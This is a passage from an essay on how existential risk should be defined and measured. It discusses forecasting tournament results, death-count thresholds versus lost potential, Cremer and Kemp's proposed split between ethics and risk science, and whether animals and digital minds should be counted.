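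A clear count also lets us check whose forecasts were right. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Forecasting Research Institute scored the participants on 38 near-term questions that had been resolved by mid-2025, and found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Nobody could have scored answers to a question such as "Will humanity lose most of its potential by 2025?", because the participants would still disagree about the answer.

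The benefit is smaller for the most important questions. Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked for decades, and if fewer than 5,000 people survive, which counts as extinction, anyone is unlikely to score the forecasts. For questions about years after 2030, the organisers therefore rewarded people for predicting one another's forecasts. Those who did this best gave lower probabilities of disaster, but this may show that they understood their colleagues rather than the risk. Clear wording doesn't guarantee a stable estimate either. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered the estimated chance of extinction by a factor of about a million, as a reader of its announcement noticed.

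A shared numerical threshold helps people see what they disagree about. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that experts gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, while superforecasters gave about 2%. Four months of discussion, with incentives to share their best arguments, did not materially change either group's views. But because the question was about deaths, the two groups were at least disagreeing about what would happen. If it had been about lost value, a low forecast might have come from someone who thought AI was safe, or from someone who thought it would kill everyone but make good use of the planet.

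Someone who cares only about humans and someone who cares about all sentient beings could take part in the same tournament, since neither wants 830 million people to die. A definition can be useful without including everything that matters. Hospitals, for example, track deaths within thirty days of an operation, although surgeons also care about pain.

### Can we keep the values out?

Cremer and Kemp propose organizing the whole field around this sort of agreement, by dividing it into four kinds of inquiry. *Extinction ethics* would ask whether human extinction is good or bad, and *existential ethics* would ask which forms of society are worth having, now and in the distant future. The other two would study what causes global catastrophes and what causes human extinction, and how likely each is. They think the last two are suited to scientific risk analysis and can proceed without waiting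 for philosophers to finish the first two.

They complain that the usual definitions combine these inquiries and so tie the science to one group's idea of a good future. For example, they object that Bostrom's definition lists permanent stagnation, even in a fair and sustainable society, alongside a nuclear war that kills everyone. They also question Ord's proposal that humanity should first make itself safe and then hold a "Long Reflection" on what its potential is. They ask how we can tell when our potential is safe if we don't yet know what it is.

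They argue for humans as the subject because *Homo sapiens* is an existing species that scientists can study empirically, unlike posthumans or "Earth-originating intelligent life" in general. They add that researchers can ask existing humans what they want and which risks they would accept.

The first part doesn't single out humans. Chickens are also an existing species, and the farming industry keeps extensive statistics on their deaths, so observability doesn't explain why we would study human deaths and not chicken deaths.

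The second part excludes chickens because they can't answer a survey. But it also excludes babies and would include an emulated physicist, so it doesn't match the human species. If the ability to take part in the discussion is what matters, some future digital minds should be counted for the same reason as adult humans. If it isn't, we need another reason to count babies, and the natural one is that what happens to them matters. That is a moral claim, and it raises the question of why it wouldn't apply to chickens too.

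The original US Constitution apportioned seats in Congress by counting each enslaved person as three-fifths of a free person. Two officials with opposite views on slavery could have calculated the same totals under this rule, but the fraction itself was a political bargain that careful counting could not justify. A larger fraction would not have meant more concern for enslaved people, since slaveholding states wanted to count them in full to gain more seats. An owner of digital minds might want to count them all for similar reasons.

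Measuring a catastrophe by its death toll involves value judgments even when only humans are counted. A death toll gives the same weight to a 90-year-old as to a 9-year-old, while a count of lost years would give the child far more. It also leaves out non-fatal harms such as blindness. A threshold of 10% of the world's population would exclude an event that killed 500 million people.

Cremer and Kemp could accept most of this. They say that risk analysis will always be "at least partly subjective and value-laden", and ask researchers to state their assumptions and separate the two inquiries where possible. A threshold based on human deaths makes its assumption clear. Someone who thinks it too narrow can see what it leaves out, which is harder with "a large fraction of expected value". But someone still has to choose whom to count before the two inquiries can be separated.

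Another argument for using death tolls rather than long-term potential doesn't depend on whether animals matter. Nobody knows whether a single global catastrophe could permanently change humanity's course, so drawing a sharp line between existential risks and lesser catastrophes requires knowledge that researchers don't have. We can be somewhat confident that a war would kill a billion people, but much less confident about whether civilisation would recover.

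The choice of threshold still matters because the headline figure tends to influence where money and attention go. The tournament's organisers asked participants how they would divide extra funding among the risks, and there would have been no forecast to support funding work on a danger that kills no humans. Cremer and Kemp propose to remedy unrepresentative values by involving far more people in the decisions. This would help poor countries and people who don't want to be uploaded. It would help hens and digital minds that don't yet have a vote only if enough voters took their side.

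Researchers who want to count other beings could publish separate figures for them next to the human one. A report on a possible nuclear winter might estimate on one line that it would kill two billion people, and on another that it would kill most of the world's large wild mammals. Hana could ignore the second line. Sam could apply his own weights to both, and neither would have to accept that the deaths of 10 million hens are a catastrophe. The report couldn't include a figure for digital minds until someone worked out how to count a copy that stops running.
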